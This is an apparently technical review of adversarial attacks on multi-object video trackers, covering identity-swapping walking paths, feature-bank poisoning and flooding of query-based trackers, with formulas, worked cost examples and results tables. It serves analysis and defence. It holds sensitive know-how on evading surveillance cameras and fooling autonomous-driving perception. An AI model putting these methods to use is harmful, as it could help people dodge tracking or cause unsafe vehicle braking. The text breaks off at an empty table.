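Let a and b be the boxes the detector draws around the attacker and the target, and let A and B be the boxes the tracker predicted for their two tracks. If d is the association cost, the tracker prefers to exchange the numbers when

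d(a,B) + d(b,A) < d(a,A) + d(b,B).

The left side is the cost of the crossed assignment, and the right side is the cost of the correct one. The exchange also requires that both crossed pairs pass the gate and that no third person fits either track better. The second condition usually holds when everyone else moves predictably.

An attacker who stands where the tracker expects the target lowers only d(a,B), which may not be enough. To lower d(b,A) as well, the attacker's own predicted box must land near the target. The attacker cannot control b or B, but can control a with the current step and A with earlier steps.

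AdvTraj plans one step at a time. In each frame it looks for the step δ that minimises

d(a(δ), B) + d(A⁺(δ), B⁺), with |δ| ≤ ε,

where a plus sign marks a prediction for the next frame. The first term moves the attacker's box to where the tracker expects the target now. The second moves the attacker's next predicted box to where the target should be next. B⁺ stands in for the target's next detection, which the attacker doesn't know yet. The limit ε keeps the movement physically possible, and was 0.35 metres per frame in the simulations, or 3.5 metres per second.

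The method finds δ by gradient descent, which needs a loss that changes smoothly. The Hungarian algorithm's output jumps from one assignment to another, so the loss leaves the algorithm out and uses only the distances it would receive. The remaining calculations are smooth. Known camera parameters convert a step on the ground into a shift of the attacker's box in the image, and the Kalman filter responds linearly to that box.

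IoU causes one more difficulty. It is zero for all boxes that don't touch, so it gives the attacker no direction in which to move. Wang and colleagues replace the cost with

1 − IoU + ρ²/c²,

where ρ is the distance between the boxes' centres and c is the diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both. The added term falls as the centres approach each other. After five rounds of descent the attacker takes the step, and the calculation starts again with the next frame until the numbers have changed.

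This version needs the tracker's settings, the camera's position and lens, the target's 3D position and precise control of movement. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern in the computed paths that a person could imitate. Wherever the attacker started, the path first led close to the target. The attacker then moved in the target's direction and changed speed abruptly.

### Why a sudden change of speed works

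The Kalman filter assumes constant speed, so it predicts a fast walker's box well ahead of their last position. If the person stops, the predicted box keeps moving, and the filter takes some frames to correct its speed estimate.

Suppose two people are walking to the right along a line, each with a box 100 pixels wide. The target's track is at 90 and moves 10 pixels per frame, so its predicted box is at 100. The attacker's track is behind it at 85 but moves 30 pixels per frame, so its predicted box is at 115. The attacker now stops, and the detector finds them at 85. The target takes a slightly longer step than expected, and the detector finds them at 110. For boxes s pixels apart, 1 − IoU is 2s/(100 + s), which gives these costs:

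| | Attacker's track, predicted at 115 | Target's track, predicted at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, seen at 85 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Target, seen at 110 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Keeping each person's ID number gives a total of 0.46 + 0.18 = 0.64, and swapping the numbers gives 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36. The tracker picks the lower total and swaps them, although both people are visible and the detector has made no mistake.

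The exchange also lasts, because each track's motion estimate has begun to follow the other person's movement. A filter with a position gain of 0.8 and a velocity gain of 0.5 next predicts the track now on the target at 138.5 and the one now on the attacker at 90.5. If the attacker is still at 85 and the target has reached 120, the total matching cost is 0.42 with the exchanged identity numbers and 1.15 with the original ones.

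An attacker who starts ahead of the target can produce the same error in reverse by speeding up suddenly as the target passes. The attacker's real box is then near the target's predicted box, and the attacker's own predicted box lags behind, near the target. If the two people walked side by side at the same steady speed, their boxes and predictions would lie close together, but neither assignment would be clearly better.

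### A target that moves exactly as predicted is safe

The exchange depends on the ten pixels between the target and its prediction. If the detector had found the target at exactly 100, the straight assignment would have totalled 0.46 + 0 = 0.46, less than the crossed one's 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52, and both people would have kept their numbers however abruptly the attacker had stopped.

This holds in general, because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality. For any three boxes X, Y and Z,

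d(X,Z) ≤ d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z),

just as a detour through a third town is never shorter than the direct road. If the tracker predicts the target exactly, b and B are the same box and d(b,B) = 0. The cost of crossing is then

d(a,B) + d(b,A) = d(a,B) + d(B,A) ≥ d(a,A),

and d(a,A) is the whole cost of the straight assignment. With two objects, the best the attacker can achieve is a tie.

When the prediction is slightly wrong, applying the inequality twice gives a limit on the attacker's advantage:

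straight cost − crossed cost ≤ 2 · d(b,B).

In the example, crossing saves 0.29, which is below the limit of 0.36. The same limit applies with d(a,A) in place of d(b,B), so both people have to deviate from their predictions. The attacker can cause one deviation by changing speed. The other has to come from the target or the detector, which is not rare. Swinging arms and legs change the width of a pedestrian's box, a person who walks steadily towards the camera does not move at a steady speed in the image, and an attacker who covers part of the target can shift the detector's box.

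The argument depends on the tracker finding the best assignment before it applies the gate. If the gate comes first, even a perfectly predicted target can lose its number. Suppose the target is seen and predicted at 100, the attacker is seen at 70 and predicted at 130, and the gate rejects any match with an IoU below 0.3. The attacker's box has an IoU of only 0.25 with its own prediction. If the tracker solves the assignment first, it matches each person to their own prediction, because the total cost is 0.75, compared with 0.92 for the crossed assignment. The gate then rejects the attacker's match, and the target keeps its number. If the gate comes first and gives the rejected pair a very large cost, only the crossed assignment can match both people, so the tracker swaps their numbers.

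Matching against a feature bank offers no comparable protection. A bank that holds features of both people can be close to each of them, even if they look nothing alike. In the fourth frame of BankTweak, Ben's feature was only 0.02 from his own track, yet swapping the two matches lowered the total distance by 0.78.

### From 100% in simulation to 45% on foot

Wang and colleagues tested the computed paths in three pedestrian scenes in the CARLA driving simulator: a square seen from a high camera, people crossing in front of a stopped car, and people walking alongside a moving one. Each scene had 100 random runs. In the real-world test, members of the research team imitated the two manoeuvres in front of a rooftop camera and a camera on a car's bonnet, without seeing the tracker's output. The table gives the range across scenes, and its last column shows how often the tracker mixed up people's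 numbers when their paths crossed without an attack.

| | Attack succeeded | Mix-ups without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Computed paths, SORT, simulation | 100% | 0–15% |
| Same paths, five other trackers, simulation | 45–93% | 0–16% |
| Human walkers, SORT, real camera | 25–37.5% | 6–16% |
| Human walkers, all six trackers, real camera | 0–45% | 0–20% |

The attacker's knowledge of the tracker explains only part of the gap. Paths computed for SORT are less effective on other trackers, but human walkers did far worse than the computed paths even against SORT. The real test also had an easier definition of success, since at least one person had to receive the other's ID number, while in simulation the two numbers had to swap and stay swapped.

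Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, a person cannot calculate the best step or carry it out precisely, so success depends on skill and instinct. Second, the simulator supplies an accurate box for each person even when one stands behind the other, but a real detector may draw a bad box around the hidden person or none at all. A person can then lose their track without the other person taking it over.

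The frame rate probably also contributed. The simulated tracker received ten frames per second, while the real camera recorded thirty. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 cm between frames at the lower rate and 5 cm at the higher one. If the trackers processed every recorded frame, a sudden stop caused a third as much error in the next prediction, and the filter could correct its estimate three times as often.

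The 45% should also be compared with the last column, because walkers reached it in two settings where ordinary crossings already led to mix-ups in 14% and 20% of cases. But a failed transfer could still disrupt the tracker. In the rooftop test, two of the trackers passed on a number in 5% of attempts or fewer, but the attacker lost their own number in 80% and 60% of attempts. That would be enough for someone who only wanted to escape a camera's existing record of them.

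The perfect score in simulation was for pedestrians. With two cars in adjacent lanes, computed paths succeeded against SORT in 83% of runs. Human drivers succeeded 67% of the time against one tracker, but made only 15 attempts.

Wang and colleagues also used simulation to test how one exchange of identities would affect a car driven by Apollo. Two pedestrians walked along a pavement towards the car, and the one behind stopped. The tracker gave the target the attacker's identity number and past positions, so the combined path appeared to turn towards the road. Apollo predicted that the target would step in front of the car and braked hard.

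In the real surveillance test, the target was a colleague who walked straight ahead at about 1.1 metres per second. A stranger might slow down, turn or step aside if someone hurried up from behind. That could spoil the attacker's timing, but it would also make the target's box harder to predict.

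## Which is harder to fool, overlap or appearance?

If an attacker can only walk or drive, appearance matching helps when the attacker and the target look different, but it can do harm when they look alike. Appearance matching also gives the tracker more evidence when an attacker can alter the video, but it adds another neural network that the attacker can try to fool.

The fairest comparison comes from AdvTraj, in which the attacker changes speed abruptly beside a target so that the tracker swaps their identity numbers. Wang and colleagues tested it on three trackers that match by overlap (SORT, ByteTrack and OC-SORT) and three that add appearance (Deep OC-SORT, BoT-SORT and StrongSORT). In ordinary video, the trackers that use appearance do better, with IDF1 scores of 80.2 to 82.3 on MOT17, compared with 76.9 to 79.3 for the others.

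### Two identical people in a simulator

In the simulator, the attacker and the target looked identical. The first figure in each cell is the attack's success rate over 100 runs. The second is how often the tracker mixed up two people in 100 crossings without an attack.

| Attack / no attack | SORT | ByteTrack | OC-SORT | Deep OC-SORT | BoT-SORT | StrongSORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High surveillance camera | 100% / 0% | 89% / 0% | 92% / 0% | 93% / 0% | 74% / 0% | 84% / 0% |
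| Crossing in front of a car | 100% / 15% | 45% / 16% | 69% / 15% | 74% / 15% | 78% / 12% | 77% / 6% |
| Walking alongside a car | 100% / 6% | 66% / 5% | 69% / 3% | 80% / 4% | 79% / 10% | 85% / 2% |

SORT's column is a special case because Wang and colleagues computed the paths for SORT and then reused them on the other trackers. In both driving scenes, the trackers that use appearance did worse (74–85%) than ByteTrack and OC-SORT (45–69%). This pattern did not hold under the surveillance camera, where BoT-SORT did best of all.

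Comparing two pairs of trackers comes close to a controlled test of adding appearance matching. Deep OC-SORT adds it to OC-SORT, and the attack's success rate was 1, 5 and 11 percentage points higher against Deep OC-SORT in the three scenes. BoT-SORT adds it to ByteTrack, but also changes the Kalman filter and corrects for camera movement. The success rate against BoT-SORT was 15 points lower than against ByteTrack in the surveillance scene, and 33 and 13 points higher in the two driving scenes.

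BoT-SORT takes the smaller of the overlap cost and half the cosine distance, which suggests how appearance can change the outcome of an attack. In the earlier example of a walker who stops abruptly, keeping the numbers costs 0.64 by overlap alone and swapping them costs 0.36. Now suppose that each person's feature is at a cosine distance of 0.10 from their own track and, because they dress differently, 0.60 from the other's. Appearance lowers the cost of each correct match to 0.05 and leaves the wrong matches unchanged. Keeping the numbers then costs 0.10, less than the 0.36 for swapping them, so the attack fails.

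If the two people look identical, each may have an appearance distance of 0.10 from both tracks. All four costs then drop to 0.05, so both possible pairings total 0.10 and position no longer counts. A tiny difference in appearance decides the match, even in frames where overlap alone would have given the right answer.

An attacker can sometimes beat this rule even when the two people are dressed differently, because a strong likeness can support a match but a poor one can't block a match that overlaps well. The overlap cost reaches 0.5 when a box is a third of its width away from the prediction, and beyond that BoT-SORT ignores appearance for the pair. If the attacker in the example had walked at 40 pixels per frame instead of 30, the prediction would be 40 pixels off after the stop. The total cost would be 0.57 + 0.05 = 0.62 for keeping the identity numbers and 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52 for swapping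 them, so the tracker would swap two people who look nothing alike.

Wang and colleagues also replayed their simulated attacks with 25 combinations of outfits and measured the cosine distance between the two people's features, averaged over all frames. The distance was about 0.29 under the surveillance camera, 0.48 at the crossing and 0.52 alongside the car, and changing the outfits shifted it by only a few hundredths. They conclude that the attack still works when people look different.

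The test is weaker than it sounds because the outfits hardly changed the measured distance. An average over all frames is also a poor guide to the moment of the exchange, when the boxes usually overlap and each may show parts of both people. The features from the two boxes are probably much closer then than they are on average.

### Different clothes in front of a real camera

In the real-world test, the attacker and target either both wore black, or one wore black and the other white. Wang and colleagues ran the recordings through all six trackers. The table again gives the attack's success rate first and the rate of mix-ups without an attack second.

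| Attack / no attack | Rooftop, similar | Rooftop, different | Crossing, similar | Crossing, different | Alongside, similar | Alongside, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% / 8% | 32.5% / 6% | 37.5% / 16% | 37.5% / 16% | 30% / 15% | 25% / 15% |
| ByteTrack | 40% / 12% | 30% / 8% | 37.5% / 16% | 32.5% / 16% | 20% / 10% | 20% / 5% |
| OC-SORT | 27.5% / 6% | 32.5% / 6% | 35% / 10% | 40% / 12% | 40% / 5% | 30% / 5% |
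| Deep OC-SORT | 45% / 14% | 22.5% / 10% | 30% / 12% | 32.5% / 8% | 45% / 20% | 20% / 10% |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% / 4% | 5% / 2% | 37.5% / 10% | 17.5% / 2% | 20% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| StrongSORT | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Averaged over the three scenes, the attack succeeded against the overlap trackers 33% of the time when people wore similar clothes and 31% when they wore different clothes. Against the trackers that use appearance, it succeeded 22% and 11% of the time. These trackers' rate of ordinary mix-ups also fell, from 7% with similar clothes to 4% with different clothes, while the overlap trackers' rate stayed at 10–11%.

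StrongSORT accounts for most of the advantage in similar clothes. Without it, the average success rate against trackers that use appearance is 31% in similar clothes, about the same as for overlap matching, and 16% in different clothes. Different clothing cut the success rate against BoT-SORT from 37.5% to 17.5% at the crossing. Against Deep OC-SORT, the rate fell from 45% to 22.5% on the rooftop and from 45% to 20% alongside the car, but did not fall at the crossing. Wang and colleagues suspect that Deep OC-SORT matches or updates appearance less robustly than the other two.

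The individual figures are uncertain. The rates for ByteTrack and OC-SORT each fell by 10 points in one scene, although both trackers ignore appearance and so can't be affected by clothing. BoT-SORT's rate at the crossing fell from 15 successes in 40 attempts to 7 in 40, a drop that chance alone would produce about one time in twelve.

The results for the scene alongside the car probably come from even fewer attempts. They are all multiples of 5%, which fits 20 attempts better than the 40 that Wang and colleagues describe. The baselines of 5% and 15% are also impossible with the 50 recordings they report for each type of clothing. The evidence that clothing helps therefore depends on the overall pattern, and even that is weaker than it looks because all the trackers processed the same walks.

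The test with cars used one black and one white vehicle. Human drivers succeeded in 27% to 67% of attempts against the overlap trackers, 40% against Deep OC-SORT, 27% against BoT-SORT and 0% against StrongSORT. With only 15 attempts and no baseline, this is weak evidence that appearance matching is harder to fool. In the simulator, computed paths for cars succeeded in 40% of runs against StrongSORT, 56% against BoT-SORT and 74% to 83% against the other four trackers, including Deep OC-SORT.

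### Why did StrongSORT resist when DeepSORT did not?

Wang and colleagues also tried the pedestrian attack on DeepSORT, which matches mainly by appearance and uses position to rule out unlikely matches. The attack succeeded in 50–75% of attempts, more than against any other tracker in the real pedestrian scenes. But DeepSORT also mixed up people in ordinary crossings, in 35–40% of cases when they wore similar clothes and 22.5–30% when they wore different clothes.

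StrongSORT also relies almost entirely on appearance, so that reliance can't explain why DeepSORT did worst and StrongSORT did best. The gap may be partly because DeepSORT keeps a bank of features, while StrongSORT keeps a moving average of them.

The difference matters when one person partly hides another, because the hidden person's box then shows both. Suppose the two people's features are at right angles, and the hidden person's box gives a mixture of 30% their own feature and 70% the front person's. The cosine distance between this mixture and the front person's track is only 0.08. If DeepSORT stores the mixture and the next frame looks the same, the total distance for the correct assignment is only 0.16 lower than for the swapped one, compared with 2 lower when the two people stand apart. With a moving average that gives the new feature a weight of 0.1, the gap is still 0.46. Real networks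 don't blend two people this neatly, but one bad box should do more damage in DeepSORT than in a tracker that uses a moving average.

Wang and colleagues use the same problem to explain why appearance matching helped less in the simulator. Most of the pixels in the simulator's box for a hidden person may belong to someone else. A real detector often misses the hidden person, so the tracker has no feature that mixes the two people to store. In the real test, the attacker walked nearer the camera than the target in half of the attempts and farther away in the rest, so that neither person was always the hidden one.

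Wang and colleagues attribute StrongSORT's resistance to a different part of the tracker, its motion model. StrongSORT multiplies the detector's expected error by one minus the confidence of the box. At a confidence of 0.9, the expected error falls to a tenth of its usual value, so the model corrects its speed estimate sooner after a walker stops. This could shorten the time during which identities can be exchanged. But the prediction in the first frame after the stop is still wrong, and computed paths succeeded against StrongSORT in 77–85% of the simulated runs. When Du and colleagues added this scaling to the tracker they were developing, its IDF1 stayed at 79.7, while a better appearance network had raised it by 2.2 points.

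They also credit StrongSORT's interpolation, which fills gaps in a track with a smooth path, but this is unlikely to have helped. Du and colleagues include interpolation only in StrongSORT++, an offline version that processes tracks after matching. Interpolation can improve the recorded positions but can't prevent a wrong match.

A simpler explanation is that the matching cost gives position a weight of only 0.02. With DeepSORT's gate, which limits the squared distance to about 9.5, position can add at most about 0.38 to the total cost of two matches. An abrupt stop therefore can't outweigh a clear difference in appearance, but it can push the attacker's box outside the gate of the attacker's own track. The attacker then loses its number without passing it to the target. This fits the rooftop test, where StrongSORT never transferred a number but attackers usually lost their own.

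### More evidence, or one more network to attack?

Wu and colleagues found that in their driving simulations, OC-SORT, which has no network for appearance, tracked about as accurately as StrongSORT. They conclude that developers can improve trackers through better motion prediction and matching, without adding networks that create "potential attack surfaces" (more parts that an attacker can target).

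Their experiments don't test that danger, because they attacked only the detector, and performance collapsed in trackers both with and without appearance matching. Shin and colleagues ran more informative experiments. With the position gate fully open, they attacked StrongSORT through both position and appearance.

| Fall in StrongSORT's IDF1 | MOT17 | MOT20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking (position) | 1.1 points | 2.9 points |
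| F&F (position) | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |
| BankTweak (appearance) | 13.6 points | 17.3 points |

StrongSORT withstood false positions well but not false appearances. Its open gate probably helped against the attacks on position, but wasn't enough alone: DeepSORT had the same open gate and still lost 19.8 points under F&F on MOT20. These results support Wu and colleagues' worry, but only for an attacker who can alter the video and knows the appearance network.

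Appearance is arguably harder to fool because it provides evidence separate from overlap. A walker can choose where to stand but can't change the colour of the target's coat. The F&F attack misplaces boxes without imitating anyone's appearance, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well against some trackers that use appearance features.

Overlap and appearance are less separate when the attacker controls the pixels, since boxes and features come from the same image. Lin and colleagues attacked people who overlapped someone else, and FairMOT had no advantage over ByteTrack there. Hijacking succeeded against 79–93% of targets in FairMOT and 59–82% in ByteTrack, depending on the dataset. Their own attack, Tracklet-Switch, succeeded about equally often against both, but it needed image changes only 53–60% as large for FairMOT, measured by the square root of the summed squared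 pixel changes. The two trackers also use different detectors, so appearance matching may not be the cause of these differences.

Lin and colleagues suggest that box matching is the more vulnerable part, because Tracklet-Switch's success rate on the two larger datasets fell more when it could not move boxes than when it could not change features. That difference takes several frames to develop; with a single attacked frame, changing only positions succeeded for 10–13% of targets and changing only features for 9–11%. The result also comes from people whose boxes already overlap, so an attacker has to move the boxes only a short way.

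Combining overlap and appearance helps most when an attacker has to falsify both, which current trackers don't always require. BoT-SORT uses the lower of the overlap and appearance distances, so falsifying one can be enough. DeepSORT falls back on overlap when appearance matching fails, and BankTweak exploits this fallback to store false features. If attackers can't alter the video frames, the evidence favours adding appearance, at least when people aren't wearing uniforms. If they can, adding an appearance network may make the tracker less secure.

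### What each attack requires

A wrong match can last longer when a tracker uses both overlap and appearance, because it corrupts the track's records of both position and appearance. In Lin and colleagues' example, two people exchanged identity numbers in FairMOT, and each track then fitted the wrong person better on both measures, so the tracker's records contained no sign of the error.

| Association cost | What the attacker must control | How long the damage lasts | What limits the attack |
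|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | AdvTraj: the attacker's own movement. Hijacking: a patch or screen on the object, or the digital frames. F&F: the digital frames. | A hijacked track can continue for two seconds at the recommended settings, and the object gets a new number. Exchanged numbers remain until another mix-up. | The gate limits how far a box can move. AdvTraj needs a target that deviates from its prediction. Hijacking must erase one box and create another. |
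| Appearance | BankTweak: the digital frames, with knowledge of the detector and the re-identification network. | Many exchanges outlasted the attack in tests that followed people for 11 more frames. A false feature stays in DeepSORT's bank for 100 matches. | Both people must be inside the position gate, and the detector must find them in all five frames. The imitations must be accurate. |
| Both combined | AdvTraj: movement, preferably beside someone who looks similar. Tracklet-Switch: the digital frames and a working copy of the tracker. *PapMOT*: a printed board. | One exchange by Tracklet-Switch lasted until the end of the video. | Different clothing hinders AdvTraj. Tracklet-Switch needs two people who overlap. The printed board worked only within about four metres of the camera. |

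## Are trackers that learn to associate any safer?

In some trackers, a neural network learns to carry each object from frame to frame as a list of numbers. These trackers have no separate association cost, gate or feature bank for an attacker to exploit, but the tests so far give no reason to think they are safer. Small changes to a single frame can make them lose people or their identities, and attacks designed for older trackers often do almost as much damage as one designed for these.

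### How a list of numbers keeps an identity

The design comes from DETR, an object detector that searches each image with a fixed set of queries. Each query is a list of numbers (a vector) that the network uses to look for one object. The network compares the queries with the image and with one another over several rounds, then turns each query into a box with a confidence score. Most queries match no object and get a low score.

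*MOTR* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) extended this method to video. When a query finds a person, MOTR keeps its final vector and uses it as a track query in the next frame, where it has to find the same person again. Training penalises the network whenever a track query lands on anyone else. Whoever a track query finds gets that query's identity number, so there is no separate matching step. A fixed set of detect queries looks for newcomers. If a detect query finds a person who already has a track query, the comparison between queries lowers the detect query's score, which prevents a second track. Adding track queries raised MOTR's IDF1 from 1.2 to 49.8.

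Later trackers improved on parts of this design. *MOTRv2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhang, 2022) added a separate detector, whose boxes show the detect queries where to look. *Bridging the Gap Between End-to-end and Non-End-to-end...* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presented CO-MOT, which follows each object with three slightly different queries so that the others can continue if one fails. *MeMOTR* (Gao and Wang, 2023) gave each track a long-term memory, a running average in which the newest frame has a weight of only 1%. *Samba* (Segu, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2024) also let tracks exchange information, because dancers and team players often move together.

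These trackers do best where people move irregularly. On the dance videos of DanceTrack, MOTRv2 reached a HOTA of 69.9 and CO-MOT 69.4, compared with 55.1 for OC-SORT and 47.7 for ByteTrack. On the street scenes of MOT17, CO-MOT scored 60.1, below ByteTrack's 63.1.

### What the design removes and what it adds

Trackers that learn to associate have no Kalman filter, so a misplaced box can't give a track a false speed the way hijacking normally does. They also have no feature bank for BankTweak to poison. AdvTraj, in which a walker changes speed abruptly, may work less well on them because it exploits a constant-speed prediction that they don't make.

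Trackers that learn to associate still confuse people who overlap. In a dance video that Yan and colleagues examined, MOTR followed a dancer correctly until one frame in which the dancer's box grew to include a neighbour. In the next frame, the track was on the wrong person.

Errors in a track query also carry over, because the network computes each new vector from the previous one. Older trackers can carry errors forward too, since hijacking and BankTweak both corrupt information that these trackers keep from frame to frame. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say that older trackers associate each frame independently and so limit the damage.

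Another weakness of MeMOTR and Samba is that they have no hit count. They start a track as soon as a detection's confidence exceeds 0.5, so false objects need to appear in only one frame, rather than two, as in the F&F tests on ByteTrack and SORT.

Bouzidi and colleagues argue mainly that the tracker can carry only a fixed number of queries into the next frame, so every false object that gets a place takes one from a real object. But Zeng and colleagues and Segu and colleagues both describe a fixed number of detect queries and a variable number of track queries. That limits how many new objects the tracker can pick up in a frame, but not how many it can follow. The limit is also high, since CO-MOT starts with 300 queries on MOT17, where a frame contains about 21 people.

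False tracks can do harm without using up a budget, because track queries suppress detect queries. When Yan and colleagues removed the track queries from a trained MOTR and let it detect everyone afresh in each frame, its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 42.5% to 60.6%. Ordinary track queries therefore interfere with detection, and false or damaged ones could too.

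### Flooding the tracker and breaking its memory

FADE, which Bouzidi and colleagues published in April 2026, consists of two white-box attacks. The first, flooding, creates false objects that the tracker keeps. The attacker changes the pixels to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

L_flood = average of (1 − cᵢ)²

L_cost = − average over real objects j of log Σᵢ exp(−C(i, j))

L_siphon = − average of cos(hᵢ(t), hⱼ(t−1))

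Here i runs over the queries that don't belong to a real object, cᵢ is a query's confidence, and h is the vector passed to the next frame. The first term pushes the confidence of these queries towards 1.

In the second term, C(i, j) measures how badly false object i fits real object j. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth substitute for the lowest cost. If three false objects have costs of 1, 5 and 6, the term is 0.98, close to the lowest. Minimising the term moves at least one false object close to each real one. MOTR uses a matching algorithm only in training, so when the tracker is running, the term can only make a false object resemble a real one, although Bouzidi and colleagues say it deceives the tracker's matching algorithm.

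The third term makes the vectors of false objects point in the same direction as those of real tracks in the previous frame, so that the network treats the false objects as continuations of those tracks.

The second attack, memory corruption, creates no objects. It minimises

L_decorr = average of cos(hᵢ(t), hᵢ(t−1))

L_erase = average of |hᵢ(t)|²

over the queries that follow real people. The first term turns each person's vector away from its own previous state, ideally to a right angle. The second shrinks the vector towards zero, which leaves less information about the person. As published, the algorithm raises the loss instead of lowering it. The sign is presumably a slip, because raising these terms would strengthen the tracks.

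Bouzidi and colleagues also tested the attacks on MOT17 with individual terms removed. A lower HOTA means a stronger attack.

| HOTA on MOT17 | CO-MOT | MeMOTR | Samba |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.16 | 67.35 | 62.91 |
| Flooding, all terms | 37.26 | 41.41 | 45.53 |
| Flooding, L_flood only | 40.25 | 41.04 | 51.50 |
| Flooding without L_cost | 36.44 | 42.53 | 53.14 |
| Flooding without L_siphon | 39.00 | 41.88 | 44.96 |
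| Memory corruption, both terms | 41.73 | 41.56 | 48.04 |
| Memory corruption without L_decorr | 53.27 | 51.79 | 61.63 |
| Memory corruption without L_erase | 41.91 | 41.90 | 52.31 |

Raising the confidence of false objects accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect on MeMOTR and most of its effect on CO-MOT. Imitating real objects is worthwhile only against Samba. In memory corruption, making successive states less alike matters far more than shrinking the vectors. The attacker doesn't need to know people's true positions. When Bouzidi and colleagues replaced these in L_cost with the tracker's own predictions, HOTA changed by less than a point.

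The name "memory corruption" may be misleading for MeMOTR. A new frame has a weight of 1% in the model's long-term memory, and a detection with a confidence of 0.5 or lower isn't added, so one attacked frame should leave the memory almost intact. The damage more likely spreads through the track query, which the network can change completely in one frame. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a plot by Bouzidi and colleagues, in which MeMOTR's stored vectors are distinct before the attack but all resemble one another afterwards.

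### Attacks on a single frame

In the main tests, each perturbation covered one frame and changed no pixel by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. Bouzidi and colleagues compared FADE with hijacking, F&F and Daedalus, which only creates many false detections.

| HOTA | No attack | Hijacking | F&F | Daedalus | FADE, memory corruption | FADE, flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR, MOT17 | 58.63 | 46.08 | 46.59 | 45.85 | 45.89 | 45.90 |
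| MOTRv2, MOT17 | 59.96 | 56.31 | 55.60 | 39.21 | 46.76 | 39.29 |
| MeMOTR, MOT17 | 67.35 | 55.92 | 54.53 | 42.41 | 41.56 | 41.41 |
| Samba, MOT17 | 62.91 | 57.40 | 52.78 | 54.40 | 48.04 | 45.53 |
| CO-MOT, MOT17 | 58.16 | 51.68 | 52.78 | 40.01 | 41.73 | 37.26 |
| MOTR, MOT20 | 55.06 | 43.62 | 41.36 | 42.07 | 40.38 | 42.63 |
| MOTRv2, MOT20 | 59.56 | 58.27 | 58.85 | 29.25 | 56.68 | 29.64 |
| MeMOTR, MOT20 | 69.61 | 57.22 | 44.54 | 62.51 | 37.70 | 57.67 |
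| Samba, MOT20 | 62.49 | 54.70 | 60.08 | 59.86 | 54.91 | 46.85 |
| CO-MOT, MOT20 | 64.31 | 57.70 | 53.80 | 33.49 | 49.28 | 33.37 |

The largest falls are severe. On MOT20, memory corruption cut MeMOTR's HOTA from 69.61 to 37.70, and flooding cut MOTRv2's from 59.56 to 29.64.

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for older trackers are not effective against trackers that learn to associate. The table supports this for hijacking and F&F against MOTRv2, especially on MOT20, where HOTA hardly changed, but not in general. Hijacking lowered MOTR on MOT17 about as far as FADE did, and Daedalus matched FADE's flooding against MOTRv2 on both datasets. In seven of the ten rows, the best older attack beat FADE's better attack or came within three points of it. FADE has a clear lead only against the two trackers with a long-term memory, Samba and, on MOT20 only, MeMOTR.

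MOTRv2 may be vulnerable to a simple flood of boxes because it accepts every box to which its extra detector assigns a confidence above 0.05. That can't be the whole explanation, since Daedalus did similar damage to CO-MOT, which has no extra detector.

MOTR seems fragile under almost any disturbance. A standard attack that only raises the tracker's error lowered its HOTA on MOT20 to 40.10, slightly lower than FADE did at its best. An older attack that blurs the tracker's view of the scene lowered it to 35.85. MOTR's results are therefore weak evidence that FADE's particular targets matter.

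The results also cast doubt on the query budget as an explanation for the harm. MOT20 has about 150 people per frame, which should bring a tracker closer to its query limit, so flooding should do more harm there than on MOT17. It did for MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, but MeMOTR lost 26 points on MOT17 and only 12 on MOT20.

At least one of the scores that Bouzidi and colleagues report for Samba under flooding on MOT20 must be wrong. They give a DetA of 12.40, an AssA of 66.34 and a HOTA of 46.85, but HOTA can't exceed the square root of DetA times AssA, which is 28.7 here.

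### Lost people or mixed-up people?

HOTA can fall because a tracker loses people's identities or because it stops reporting people. On MOT17, memory corruption left MOTR's DetA at about 50 but cut its AssA from 70.38 to 42.18, so the tracker still found people but didn't keep their identities. For MeMOTR on MOT20, the share of true boxes with the right identity fell from 73% to 32%, while the share of reported boxes with the right identity fell only from 98% to 79%. MeMOTR's score fell mainly because it missed more people, although identity switches also became about ten times as frequent.

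Bouzidi and colleagues flooded frame 10 of a MOT17 video. By frame 11, MeMOTR had dropped every track, real and false, and it started no new ones until frame 25. Gao and Wang set MeMOTR to keep a lost track for 15 frames on MOT17, the same length as this gap. Perhaps the damaged track queries could no longer find anyone but still suppressed the detect queries until the tracker deleted them.

A single gap of that length can't explain the scores in the table. Flooding lowered MeMOTR's DetA on MOT17 from 57.87 to 34.83, even though the videos average about 800 frames. The scores probably come from short clips or repeated attacks, so they are a poor guide to how one altered frame would affect a long recording.

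### Simulated blur and interference

Loud sound can shake a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture, and electromagnetic interference can add coloured stripes. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated both effects for three frames at a time, within limits based on earlier experiments with real cameras. Their search adjusted the blur or the stripes instead of individual pixels.

MOTR was again the most affected. Blur designed to corrupt its memory lowered HOTA on MOT20 from 55.06 to 36.17, and AssA from 75.89 to 39.72. The other four trackers lost between 5 and 14 points across all the tests, and Samba was especially sensitive to blur.

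Much of this damage may have little to do with queries or memory. With stripes, changing the attacker's aim from flooding to memory corruption made less than one point of difference to any tracker, which suggests that the stripes did harm mainly by spoiling the picture. A comparison with random stripes would help to settle this. Blur became more damaging as the search went on. In one test, MOTR's HOTA was 49.6 after ten rounds and 39.9 after 100. But the search began with the weakest blur, so the later rounds may just have made it stronger.

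Bouzidi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the attacks on real hardware. Speed would also be an obstacle, since computing a perturbation took about three seconds per frame on a high-end graphics card. They suggest preparing perturbations in advance on another tracker.

### Related designs share weaknesses

To test this, they computed attacks on one tracker and applied them to the others. They used three attacked frames on MOT17, so the scores are not comparable with those from one-frame attacks.

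| Target, HOTA on MOT17 | No attack | Strongest attack computed on the target itself | Attacks computed on other trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
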